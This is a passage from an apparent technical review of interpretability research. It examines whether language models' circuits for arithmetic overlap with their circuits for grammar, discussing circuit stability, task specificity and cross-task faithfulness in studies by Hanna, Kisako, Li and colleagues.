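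Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average IoU over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8, although they describe this threshold as tentative. They also point out that IoU treats all edges alike, so a stable core may remain while less important edges change.

Better estimates remove some of the instability. EAP-IG gives the gradients at all its blended prompts equal weight, as though a component's output changed by the same amount at every step, but most of the change may happen between two of the blends. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) introduce CEAP, which weights each gradient by the change in its own step. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and were about as faithful.

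Wording is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate GPT-2 small circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts built from several sentence templates. The prompts fell into two groups by template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost nothing across groups, although all the prompts tested agreement. This seems to conflict with the 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for reworded prompts, but they did not reword the agreement prompts, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Single-prompt circuits are noisier than averaged ones, but noise alone would have made overlap low within groups too.

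In the arithmetic control, a bare sum has one simple template, while a grammar task may have several, so an IoU between their circuits reflects the templates as well as the abilities. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways. They mention another group's proposal to define circuits for templates instead. Training models to use fewer connections did not clearly solve the problem.

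A model may use different circuits for different kinds of sum, in which case its "arithmetic circuit" depends on which sums the researchers included. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) asks whether a model uses a consistent circuit across the subtasks of one task, and reports that this consistency predicts how well the model handles longer or differently structured inputs. Arithmetic and Boolean expressions are two of the three case studies.

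Instability under resampling mostly lowers the measured overlap between circuits. If two circuits for the same task share only 0.56 of their edges after resampling, an IoU of 0.11 between two tasks is better compared with 0.56 than with 1. Random error is therefore more likely to hide a shared mechanism than to create the appearance of one. It is also unlikely to produce a consistent difference between two groups of tasks, such as the cluster of formal tasks that Hanna and colleagues found, though a systematic difference in templates could.

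### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Comparing circuits also assumes that the circuit extracted on sums does something specific to sums. Earlier researchers often took shared parts as evidence of a shared method. Li and Subramani describe two examples. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that the circuits for the John and Mary task and for Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar string-editing operations, and showed that these could be combined to represent more complex operations.

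Li and Subramani object that a component might appear in both circuits because every task needs it. They tested this in five models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary task, a multiple-choice question about colours and two sets of science questions. Each task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 prompts. They set a circuit's outputs to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on 200 other prompts.

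If circuits were task-specific, removing the addition circuit should harm addition more than removing the circuit for science questions does. But across tasks and models, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Removing a circuit hurt much more than removing random components, so the circuits' components did matter, but they mattered to other tasks nearly as much as to their own. Different tasks' circuits had an average IoU of 0.56, while circuits that EAP-IG and a second extraction method found for the same task averaged only 0.23. The choice of method therefore affected a circuit more than the choice of task did.

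In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the start of the text, where it probably did nothing useful. Another attended to the tokens that mattered for the task, such as the digits in a sum or the names in a sentence about John and Mary.

The result is less damaging to the arithmetic control than it first appears. Li and Subramani removed whole components, and a model that has lost most of its MLP layers probably can't do any task. In the Gemma-2 models, a circuit included more than 20 of the 26 MLP layers, so removing one task's circuit is unlikely to do much more damage than removing another's. Too few MLP layers remained outside the circuit to build a random control set with the same mix of components. The main studies instead compare edges, and two tasks can use the same MLP layers but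 connect them to different attention heads.

Li and Subramani also repeated the test with average activations instead of zeros, and the gap was still only 1.6 points.

The component circuits were stable but shared by all tasks. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were specific to a task, and removing a task's own circuit lowered performance by 29.4 points more than removing another task's. But they describe the task poorly because they varied from one prompt to the next, and typically only 3.9% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit belonged to the circuit for the task as a whole. Li and Subramani didn't test edge circuits, which may lie somewhere between the two.

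They also consider a reply to their own criticism, which is that training may lead a model to build general tools, such as a way of copying information from earlier in the text, and use them for many tasks. Reuse would then be part of how the model generalises, and the shared parts would be worth studying for their own sake. On this view, the overlap between sums and grammar is real, but it doesn't show that the two abilities have a special connection. To show that, the overlap would have to be larger than the overlap between sums and tasks that resemble neither sums nor grammar.

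Addition was a partial exception to the lack of specificity. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into the components they shared and those unique to one. For most tasks, removing the shared components did the most harm, and removing the task's unique components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself. But removing the components unique to addition cut accuracy on addition by 95% and on other tasks by only 25%. The two extraction methods also agreed more on the neurons for addition than on those for any other task. Models of up to 4 billion parameters therefore seem to have some parts specific to addition, as a control task requires. None of the other five tasks tested grammar, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether those parts also help a model choose between "is" and "are".

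## The first control: bare sums and repeated tokens

In the earlier of the two main studies, Hanna and colleagues set out to test a claim about grammar. They first compared tasks written as sentences and found a small overlap between formal and functional circuits. They then used bare sums and a second task made of random tokens to check whether the sentences had caused the overlap.

### Ten tasks in five models

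The models were Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B (the paper's accuracy table lists Qwen 2.5 instead of Qwen-2). All five are base models, not trained to follow instructions, and were the largest that the circuit-finding tools could handle. For each task, the researchers used 500 examples and the 85% cut-off. They also ran the capital task in reverse, from city to country, so each model has eleven circuits. The table gives their average size across the five models.

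| Task | Example and expected continuation | Share of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Formal: gendered pronouns | "Maria said that", then "she" | 0.40% |
| Formal: subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet", then "are" | 0.71% |
| Formal: negative polarity | "The customer that the managers liked has", then "never" and not "ever" | 2.24% |
| Formal: hypernymy (naming the category) | "Roses are a type of", then "flower" | 4.75% |
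| Formal: Wug Test | one "trult", then two "trults" | 2.08% |
| Functional: John and Mary | John gives a bottle of milk to "Mary" | 3.24% |
| Functional: Entity Tracking | "The apple is in Box F", and later "Box F contains the", then "apple" | 4.54% |
| Functional: Colored Objects | a list with an orange textbook and a question about its colour, then "orange" | 3.00% |
| Functional: Greater-Than | a war from 1842 to "18", then 43 to 99 | 1.05% |
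| Functional: Country-Capital | "France, whose capital,", then "Paris" | 0.99% |
| Functional: Capital-Country | the same in reverse | 1.78% |

Accuracy was above 90% on most tasks, and the lowest scores were all on functional tasks. Llama-3 got only 55% of the John and Mary prompts right, and OLMo got 42% on Entity Tracking and 55% on Colored Objects. Some of the functional circuits may therefore describe a mechanism that works only part of the time.

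### Low overlap everywhere

The median IoU was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, and 0.11 over all pairs. These values don't fit the prediction that formal circuits share many edges with one another and none with functional circuits.

Chance doesn't explain even these low values. Besides the hypergeometric test, the researchers built 20 dummy circuits for each task and model by giving every edge a random score, keeping the top-scoring ones and deleting any that led nowhere. Most had an IoU below 0.02 with the real circuit. This baseline is more realistic than drawing edges uniformly at random, but it doesn't favour connections between MLP layers as real circuits do.

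Grouping the tasks by IoU also failed to separate formal from functional tasks. The Wug Test, agreement and negative polarity formed a group, but the next task to join them was Greater-Than, which involves comparing years and is undisputedly functional. Hypernymy joined the three tasks about people and objects, which may not be an error, since some researchers class it as world knowledge.

The low overlap among formal tasks may partly reflect differences among the tasks themselves. Choosing "are" over "is" and choosing "flower" over "gem" have little in common beyond being labeled formal. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) looked for the units that respond to each of 67 syntactic phenomena in seven open models. Three kinds of English agreement (subject-verb, anaphor and determiner-noun) used overlapping units, while some other phenomena did not. The study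 selected units by their responses, using a method borrowed from brain localizers, so the size of its overlaps can't be compared with an IoU between circuits. Its results still suggest that more similar formal tasks would have overlapped more.

### Whether functional circuits contain formal ones

The recall test gave little support for the idea that functional circuits contain the formal ones, as they might if sentences caused the overlap between the two. Grouping tasks by recall put the formal tasks together, but Greater-Than was again in the same group, and the two capital tasks were loosely attached to that group.

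Circuit sizes limited how much overlap this test could find. The Country-Capital circuit, with 0.99% of the edges, can contain at most 44% of the negative polarity circuit and 21% of the hypernymy circuit. No functional circuit could contain the whole hypernymy circuit, because on average they are all smaller.

The test also checks whether functional circuits contain a whole formal circuit, which the sentence-form explanation does not require. If every task written as a sentence needed the same few hundred edges to work out which noun a phrase depends on, all the circuits would overlap slightly, and recall would be low for the larger ones. Removing the sentences is a better test of this explanation.

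### Sums and random tokens

Hanna and colleagues took their arithmetic problems from Nikankin and colleagues. The task, which they call Math, consists of additions, subtractions and multiplications such as "25 + 3 =". They ran it only on Llama-3 8B because of how the models split numbers into tokens.

Their other task, Echo, has even less to do with language. The prompt gives four different tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, followed by a colon, and the model has to repeat the last of the four. Two solved examples come first to show the task. In the corrupted prompt, a different token replaces the fourth. A random string has no grammar and no meaning as a whole, so Echo is a rough counterpart of the nonword lists in brain localizers. Unlike those lists, Echo requires the model to perform a task on the string.

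The two controls' overlap with formal tasks averaged 0.09, but it should have vanished if sentences caused it. The figure for functional tasks posed in sentences is close, at 0.11, although the comparison is loose because 0.09 is a mean from one model and 0.11 is a median of averages over five. Neither control was especially similar to any other task. Echo overlapped slightly more with Colored Objects, John and Mary, Entity Tracking and hypernymy than with the rest. In the first three, the answer is a word already in the prompt, so they may share a copying mechanism with Echo. Hypernymy requires no copying, so its overlap with Echo is harder to explain.

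Hanna and colleagues' March 2025 preprint had only two controls without sentences, Math and Echo. In the journal version (*Computational Linguistics*, March 2026), they moved both to an appendix and wrote a sentence-free version of every functional task. Colored Objects, for example, became "orange textbook, red puzzle, purple cup; textbook:", and the capital task became an analogy, "The Netherlands: Amsterdam:: France:". They again used only Llama-3, because the smaller models struggled with these abstract prompts.

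The new versions produced similar results. The two capital tasks still resembled each other, as did Colored Objects and Entity Tracking. The stripped-down John and Mary task was less like the latter two than the original had been. The overlap with formal tasks stayed low but above zero. The new versions strengthen the control because it now covers situation modelling and world knowledge as well as formal reasoning.

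### How much a sum circuit could overlap

The circuit for sums contains only 0.15% of Llama-3's edges, far fewer than any circuit in the main experiment. Kisako and colleagues extracted a top 2.5% circuit from Llama-3.1-8B that is about 17 times as large. It recovered 58% of the gap on their sums, while Hanna and colleagues' circuit recovered at least 85% on theirs. The kinds of sum used probably explain much of the difference in recovery. Hanna and colleagues used two numbers and kept the operator the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so their circuit could omit the edges needed to read operators and handle an intermediate result.

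Such a small circuit makes a low IoU almost inevitable, because the IoU of two circuits can't exceed the ratio of the smaller circuit's size to the larger's. The table gives this maximum for each formal task and for Greater-Than. It uses sizes averaged over five models, so the values for Llama-3 will differ.

| Other task | Highest possible IoU with sums | Highest possible IoU with Echo |
|---|---|---|
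| Gendered pronouns | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Negative polarity | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| Hypernymy | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Wug Test | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Average of the five formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Greater-Than | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Hanna and colleagues give one average IoU for sums and Echo together, but the same IoU could mean heavy sharing for sums and light sharing for Echo. If sums alone also averaged about 0.09, that would be about 60% of their ceiling, and most of the sum circuit's edges would also be in a typical formal circuit. For Echo, 0.09 would be only about 15% of the ceiling.

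The ceiling also weakens a finding about sums and Greater-Than. Both are numerical tasks, and Hanna and colleagues thought it notable that the two circuits "do not have especially high overlap". But if the Greater-Than circuit in Llama-3 is about average in size, the IoU could not have exceeded 0.14 even if that circuit contained every edge of the sum circuit. Recall would have been more informative, since it measures the share of the sum circuit that lies inside the Greater-Than circuit. The researchers reported recall for the sentence-free versions of the functional tasks, but not for Math or Echo.

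IoU can be low even between very similar tasks and without a large difference in size. Hanna and colleagues rewrote Greater-Than as a statement about the price range of a purse and as a rising sequence of numbers. All versions require the model to continue with a larger number, but in Llama-3 the IoU between them was only 0.25 to 0.31.

### The edges that every circuit shares

Since the overlap remained when the prompts weren't sentences, Hanna and colleagues looked for its source in the edges shared by all the circuits in the main experiment. A shared stage for processing the input seemed a likely source. Earlier research suggests that a model's first layers join tokens into words and relate them to their context, which every prompt would require, whether or not it is a sentence.

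The shared edges don't fit that description. They start and end throughout the model, from the first layer to the last. Of these edges, 69% connect one MLP layer to another, 9% run from an MLP layer to the logits, and 7% run from the input to an MLP layer. In total, 96% have an MLP layer at one or both ends, even though models have far more attention heads than MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". Its function is unclear, because other researchers have variously linked MLP layers to joining tokens, storing facts and task-specific calculations.

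Removing the backbone could at least halve every circuit and still lower the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10, because IoU is a ratio. Suppose two circuits have 1,000 distinct edges between them and share 110, an IoU of 0.11. If the removal leaves 500 distinct edges, 50 of them shared, the IoU is 0.10. The removal has then deleted 60 of the 110 shared edges and about half of the edges that only one circuit had. For this to happen, the researchers must have removed more than the edges common to all circuits, as the shrinkage already suggested.

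On this reading, the backbone accounts for most of the shared edges, as Hanna and colleagues conclude, but the rest of each circuit overlaps almost as much. The general-purpose MLP backbone therefore only partly explains why formal and functional circuits overlap. For sums, the backbone is a particularly likely place for overlap, because MLP layers do the calculating.

### Circuits that perform each other's tasks

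Cross-task faithfulness separated the groups more clearly, with medians of 0.11 within the formal group and 0.14 within the functional group, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between them. The formal tasks formed one cluster. Greater-Than, John and Mary, Colored Objects and Entity Tracking formed a second, and the two capital tasks formed a third. This split among the functional tasks is consistent with the separation hypothesis, which requires only that they stay apart from the formal ones.

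The researchers then repeated the analysis with circuits made of whole nodes and with circuits made of neurons, to check that the result didn't depend on using edges. For a node, the estimate multiplies the change in each entry of its output by the gradient at that entry, then adds up the products. For neurons, which here means individual entries in the output vector of a head or MLP layer, the researchers kept the products separate.

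These circuits were much larger, because including a node amounts to including every edge that leaves it. Depending on the task, node circuits contained 14% to 37% of the nodes and neuron circuits 12% to 40% of the neurons. IoU again showed no sign of a formal network, but cross-task faithfulness separated the two groups more sharply than it did for edge circuits. The node circuits for negative polarity and agreement performed relatively well on each other's tasks, the Wug Test and gendered pronouns. Among neuron circuits, the similarity was spread more evenly across the formal tasks. At both levels, the formal tasks formed their own cluster.

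The separation also held at a stricter cut-off of 90%. The IoU clusters still had hypernymy and Greater-Than on the wrong sides, while the faithfulness clusters matched the formal and functional groups exactly. But the average Wug Test circuit shrank from 2.08% of the edges to 1.11%, and the circuits for hypernymy and both capital tasks shrank slightly, which is a sign of instability. If the edges are in the same order, the smallest circuit that recovers 90% of the performance should never be smaller than the smallest one that recovers 85%. Something else must have differed between the two runs, such as the edge scores or how the researchers searched for the cut-off.

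Hanna and colleagues conclude that models have a loose collection of formal mechanisms. Circuits drawn from the collection do better on formal tasks than other circuits, but no formal task needs all of it, and a model may be able to solve one task in several ways. They compare this with degeneracy in the brain, where different neural circuits can produce the same behaviour. Degeneracy is evidence against a strict module, which should be necessary as well as sufficient. There is some precedent for it in language models, where components that had seemed unimportant sometimes take over the function of a disabled part of a circuit.

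The clusters may also have a simpler cause. The model can copy its answer from the prompt in three of the functional tasks but in none of the formal tasks, so some of the separation could reflect the difference between copying a word and producing a new one. Greater-Than is evidence against this being the full explanation, because its answers are not in the prompt and it still fell in the functional cluster.

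### What the sums can support

Sums, random tokens and six stripped-down functional tasks contain no sentences, yet all of them still overlapped with formal tasks. This is good evidence against the sentence-form explanation. The overlap doesn't point to a special link between arithmetic and grammar either, since 0.09 is about the overlap between any two tasks in the study.

But this evidence comes from one model and one way of writing a sum. The main result was an average over five models from different developers, and any of the other four might organise arithmetic differently. Hanna and colleagues also pooled three operators in a single circuit, so the overlap with grammar could differ for multiplication, which seems to need more attention heads than addition.

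A larger gap is that Hanna and colleagues never measured cross-task faithfulness, which had separated formal from functional tasks, between the control tasks and the formal tasks. For Math and Echo, they reported only IoU. For the sentence-free versions of the functional tasks, they added recall against the formal tasks, but they used cross-task faithfulness only to compare each version with its worded original. The circuits for the worded tasks had a faithfulness of nearly 1 on the sentence-free versions, except for John and Mary. This held even for Greater-Than, where the circuits for the sentence about the war and for "1842 < 18" had a very low IoU. Two circuits with few edges in common can therefore do the same job, so the low IoU between sums and agreement doesn't show whether the circuit for one could do the other.

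The results for tasks in sentences suggest that the circuit for a sum could not perform an agreement task. Functional circuits recovered almost none of the performance on formal tasks, and formal circuits did no better on functional ones, although both kinds of task were in English. If circuits don't transfer even between tasks that share wording, there is little reason to expect the circuit for a sum to do better. But this is an inference from other tasks. Hanna and colleagues did not run the circuit for a sum on an agreement prompt, though Kisako and colleagues did.

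## Ten matched tasks: ability, wording or structure

Kisako and colleagues ran the test that Hanna and colleagues left out. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums recovered −0.01 of the performance gap on agreement prompts, so the model preferred the wrong verb about as strongly as it did with every edge corrupted. The agreement circuit recovered 0.24 of the gap on sums, 40% of what the sum circuit recovered. The first result fits a model that handles grammar and arithmetic separately, but the second is harder to interpret.

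The same team had earlier compared a model's internal representations of language and arithmetic in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2025). For the circuit study, they chose ten tasks that could show whether two circuits are alike because their tasks need the same ability, use the same vocabulary, or have inputs with the same structure.

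| Task | Prompt | Answer | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in figures | The answer to 2 * 12 + 3 = is | 27 | 67–96% |
| Sums in words | The answer to two times twelve plus three equals is | twenty-seven | 41–85% |
| Word problems | a short story with numbers and a question | a number | 11–37% |
| Spelling out | The spelled-out form of 2 * 12 + 3 is | two times twelve plus three | 100% |
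| Writing in figures | The numerical formula for two times twelve plus three is | 2 * 12 + 3 | 100% |
| Parsing a sum | The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is | 2 * 5 | 61–100% |
| Parsing a sentence | The head word of the lowest constituent of the sentence 'many students study' is | students | 75–95% |
| Agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | 43–100% |
| Pronouns | The mother cried because | she | 79–93% |
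| Categories | roses, and other | flower | 30–99% |

The last three are versions of formal tasks that Hanna and colleagues also used. A category prompt can have several right answers, so Kisako and colleagues add up the probabilities of all valid category names and subtract the total for the other prompt's names. Both prompts in a word-problem pair use the same story with different numbers.

Accuracy varies a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B is the best of the five at sums written in digits and the worst at word problems. Qwen3-1.7B gets only 43% of the agreement items and 30% of the category items right, so its circuits for those tasks partly reflect how it gets them wrong.

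### Calculating and converting

Four of the tasks use the same set of expressions, and together they cross two notations with two abilities:

| | Answer in figures | Answer in words |
|---|---|---|
| Expression in figures | calculate (27) | spell out |
| Expression in words | write in figures | calculate (twenty-seven) |

If the notation of the input or the answer determined which circuit a model uses, each calculating circuit would most resemble one of the converting circuits.

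The circuits group clearly by ability rather than by wording or structure. Kisako and colleagues report that IoU was generally low across the ten tasks but relatively high between the two calculating tasks and between the two converting tasks. Cross-task faithfulness gives the same grouping. The next table averages the published scores for each kind of pair, after dividing each score by that of the target task's own circuit.

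| Model | Pairs with the same ability | Pairs with the same input notation | Pairs with the same answer notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

In every model, a circuit found on one task did nearly as well on another task as that task's own circuit when the two tasks shared an ability, and much worse when they shared only a notation. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums written in words scored 0.61 on sums written in digits, against 0.60 for the digit circuit itself.

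The two calculating tasks also share their opening words ("The answer to"), but this probably did little to raise their score, since the two converting tasks open differently ("The spelled-out form of" and "The numerical formula for") and replaced each other just as well.

The averages hide how much recovery depended on direction. Converting circuits recovered 0.56 to 0.90 of the calculating circuits' score on sums, while calculating circuits recovered only 0.13 to 0.60 on the converting tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the spelling-out circuit recovered 0.71 of the sum circuit's score, although its own task requires no calculation.

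Scoring only the first token may be part of the reason. To begin "two times twelve plus three", a model needs to find the first number and turn it into a word. The circuit for this has to bring information about a number to the end of the prompt, as does the circuit for a sum. Because the converting tasks share this step with sums, they are a cleaner test of notation than of calculation.

### A score of one half

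On sums, a circuit should start to favour the right answer at a faithfulness of roughly 0.5. Suppose the full model puts 27 ahead of 18 by 5 points on the clean prompt, and 18 ahead of 27 by 5 points on the corrupted one. A circuit that leaves the two answers tied then has a faithfulness of (0 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.5. The two leads should be about equal on average because both sums come from the same generator.

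By this measure, the sum circuit's score of 0.60 in Qwen3-8B means that the correct answer, 27, leads by only about 1 point out of 5. The agreement circuit's score of 0.24 means that the wrong answer, 18, still leads by about 2.6 points. The agreement circuit weakens the wrong answer but doesn't get the sum right, so dividing 0.24 by 0.60 to get 40% overstates its ability.

The undivided scores on sums in figures are below. Each row is a different circuit.

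| Circuit | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in figures | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Word problems | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Spelling out | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Writing in figures | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Parsing a sum | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
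| Parsing a sentence | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Agreement | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Pronouns | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Categories | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

In four of the five models, all three circuits for tasks that require calculation score above 0.5, the two converting circuits score near 0.5, and no language circuit reaches 0.5. This supports the main claim of Kisako and colleagues better than their own divided scores do. In the fifth model, Gemma-2-2B, which is the least accurate at sums, even the sum circuit scores below 0.5.

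Word problems are written in sentences, so if sentence form made circuits alike, the word-problem circuit should have been closer to the language tasks than the sum circuit was. On agreement and pronouns it was hardly any closer. It scored 0.00 on agreement in Qwen3-8B and 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the agreement circuit itself scored 1.60. On bare sums it did about as well as the sum circuit.

### Language circuits on sums, and sum circuits on language

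Kisako and colleagues class four tasks as arithmetic (the two kinds of sum, word problems and parsing a sum) and four as linguistic (agreement, pronouns, categories and parsing a sentence). The undivided scores have the following averages within and between these groups.

| Model | Arithmetic circuits on other arithmetic tasks | Language circuits on arithmetic tasks | Language circuits on other language tasks | Arithmetic circuits on language tasks |
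|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Arithmetic circuits do best on arithmetic, as the ability reading predicts. But in every model, language circuits recover more on arithmetic tasks than arithmetic circuits do on language tasks, about five times as much in Qwen3-8B. In the three Qwen3 models, language circuits even do better on arithmetic tasks than on other language tasks.

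The category circuit in Qwen3-8B is an extreme case. It scored 0.29 on sums in figures, but only 0.07 on agreement and 0.08 on pronouns. If both of those belong with it in a language group, the group isn't very coherent. Llama-3.1-8B looks more like the models in the study by Hanna and colleagues, where circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks. Its pronoun circuit recovered 0.94 of the full model's gap on agreement. (The divided score for that pair is 0.59, because the agreement circuit itself reaches 1.60. Here the division hides a strong transfer, whereas on sums it exaggerates a weak one.)

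Every circuit here has 2.5% of the edges, so circuit size can't directly explain the lopsidedness. It may explain it indirectly, because the cut-off that leaves the sum circuit incomplete probably lets edges into the agreement circuit that agreement doesn't need, and some of those may be useful for any task.

Another possibility is that sums are easier to disturb. The circuit for a sum seems to be spread over many weak edges, so putting clean values on almost any set of edges might pull the result away from 18. Agreement seems to depend on fewer and stronger edges, so clean values on other edges would leave the wrong verb more probable than the right one. If this is right, random circuits with a realistic mix of components should also score well above 0 on sums and close to 0 on agreement, and the effect could account for a good part of the 0.2 to 0.3 that language circuits recover.

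### Parsing a sum and parsing a sentence

The third contrast concerns structure. In "many students study", the first two words belong together, and in "students often study", the last two do. Arithmetic expressions can differ in the same way, as in 6 * 2 + 5 and 6 + 2 * 5, where the multiplication comes first and last respectively. Kisako and colleagues ask the model which part of an expression to calculate first, and which word heads the innermost group in a sentence. The prompts in each pair use the same numbers, or the same noun and verb, so they differ mainly in grouping. If a model had one mechanism for hierarchical structure, the circuit for each parsing task should also work on the other.

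The sentence-parsing and sum-parsing circuits mostly can't do each other's tasks. On parsing a sum, the sentence-parsing circuit scored between −0.04 and 0.18, the lowest of all ten circuits in every model. On parsing a sentence, the sum-parsing circuit scored between 0.04 and 0.26, while the sentence-parsing circuit scored between 0.51 and 1.26. Kisako and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of a shared circuit, even in the setting where sentences and sums have the most in common.

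The evidence on the arithmetic side is weak, though, because the method hardly found a circuit for parsing a sum. On this task, the task's own circuit scored 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.46 and 0.57 in the other four models. A score of one half means the model is undecided, so these circuits leave it roughly undecided or still favouring the wrong answer. Yet those other four models get at least 99.8% of the items right.

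Unrelated circuits do almost as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the agreement, pronoun and category circuits scored 0.40 or 0.41 on parsing a sum, about 80% of the score of that task's own circuit. In Qwen3-1.7B, every circuit except the one for parsing a sentence scored between 0.42 and 0.44, against 0.46 for the task's own circuit. Choosing "she" over "he" is unlikely to involve the order of operations. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the positions of two operators, so many circuits can probably blur the difference between them without parsing anything.

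The circuits for agreement, pronouns and categories scored between −0.06 and 0.11 on sentence parsing, so parsing has little in common with the other language tasks. The conversion circuits did much better. The circuit for spelling out scored 0.64 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the one for writing in figures scored 1.14 in Gemma-2-2B, close to the 1.26 of parsing's own circuit. Both parsing and conversion require the model to pick something out of a short phrase in the prompt and reproduce it, so the parsing task probably measures that ability as much as it measures syntax.

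Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not parse sums. In models other than Gemma-2-2B, the sum-parsing circuit scored only 0.12 to 0.29 on sums written in figures, which would be odd if models had to work out the order of operations. A model might instead calculate several terms at once, from memory or with heuristics like those Nikankin and colleagues describe. Kisako and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the whole separation between arithmetic and grammar, because a model that doesn't treat a sum as a nested structure would have no parsing mechanism for the two to share.

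Other evidence makes that less likely. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) studied the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2-3B on expressions with three single-digit numbers, two operators and sometimes brackets. They kept the 4,401 of 8,547 prompts that the model answered correctly and converted the residual stream after each layer into logits, as if that layer were the last. In 63.6% of the prompts, the intermediate result (9 for 2 + 3 * 3) was the top token at some point between layers 16 and 27, and it always reached the top after an MLP layer, not after attention.

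They also trained a classifier on the model's activations at each operator, just after the first attention layer. It predicted with 100% accuracy whether the operator would apply first or second. Swapping a few entries between the vectors for "+" and "*" could make the model prefer the answer it would get by working from left to right, though they show this only for particular examples. The model therefore has information about the order of operations very early, and seems to use it. Kisako and colleagues' question ("The first term to calculate") may make a model describe the order of operations, which could require different edges than following it does.

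The way the question is asked does seem to matter. In a preliminary version of the study, published in Japanese without peer review (木迫, 栗林 and 笹野 (2026), *大規模言語モデル内における文法回路と計算回路の重なり*), the model instead had to parse by adding brackets, turning 2 * 1 + 3 into ( 2 * 1 ) + 3 and "Hard students study" into "( Hard students ) study". The two parsing circuits fell into different clusters. In the later version they are sometimes close together, even though neither can do the other's task.

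### Do the models agree on the groups?

Kisako and colleagues cluster the circuits by their divided scores on the ten tasks. They start with each circuit in its own group and repeatedly merge the two groups whose merger least increases the spread within groups, which produces a tree. Cutting the tree at different heights gives two, three or more clusters. The trees show the broad split between arithmetic and language, but the sum-parsing circuit changes groups between models and settings.

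To check whether the five models produce the same clusters, they use the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It starts from the 45 possible pairs among ten tasks and asks whether two models agree on which pairs belong together. It then corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (maximum agreement − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means identical clusters, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, suppose one model splits the tasks into groups of seven and three, and a second model makes the same split but moves one of the seven to the smaller group. The ARI is 0.60. The averages over the ten pairs of models were close to that or lower:

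| Number of clusters | Mean ARI | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The researchers call this reasonably high agreement. The word they use in the appendix, "moderate", seems better, since some pairs of models score 0.2 or 0.3. They also compared the uncut trees by correlating the heights at which each pair of tasks joins. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B had nearly the same tree, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Llama-3.1-8B had correlations of only 0.45 to 0.59 with the others.

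Llama's difference could come from the model or from the way first-token scoring treats its whole-number tokens. Either way, the ARI only measures whether models agree with one another, and two models could agree perfectly on clusters that had nothing to do with language and arithmetic.

The preliminary version tested the split itself by comparing pairs of arithmetic tasks with mixed pairs of one arithmetic and one language task, counting the two converting tasks as language. In Qwen3-8B, the average divided faithfulness was 0.72 for the arithmetic pairs and 0.38 for the mixed pairs, and the average IoU was 0.28 and 0.24, respectively. The differences were statistically significant in all four models it covered, but the significance test treats the pairs as independent even though each task appears in many of them. The IoU gap is also small, and both IoU averages are far above chance.

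### Larger circuits and complete answers

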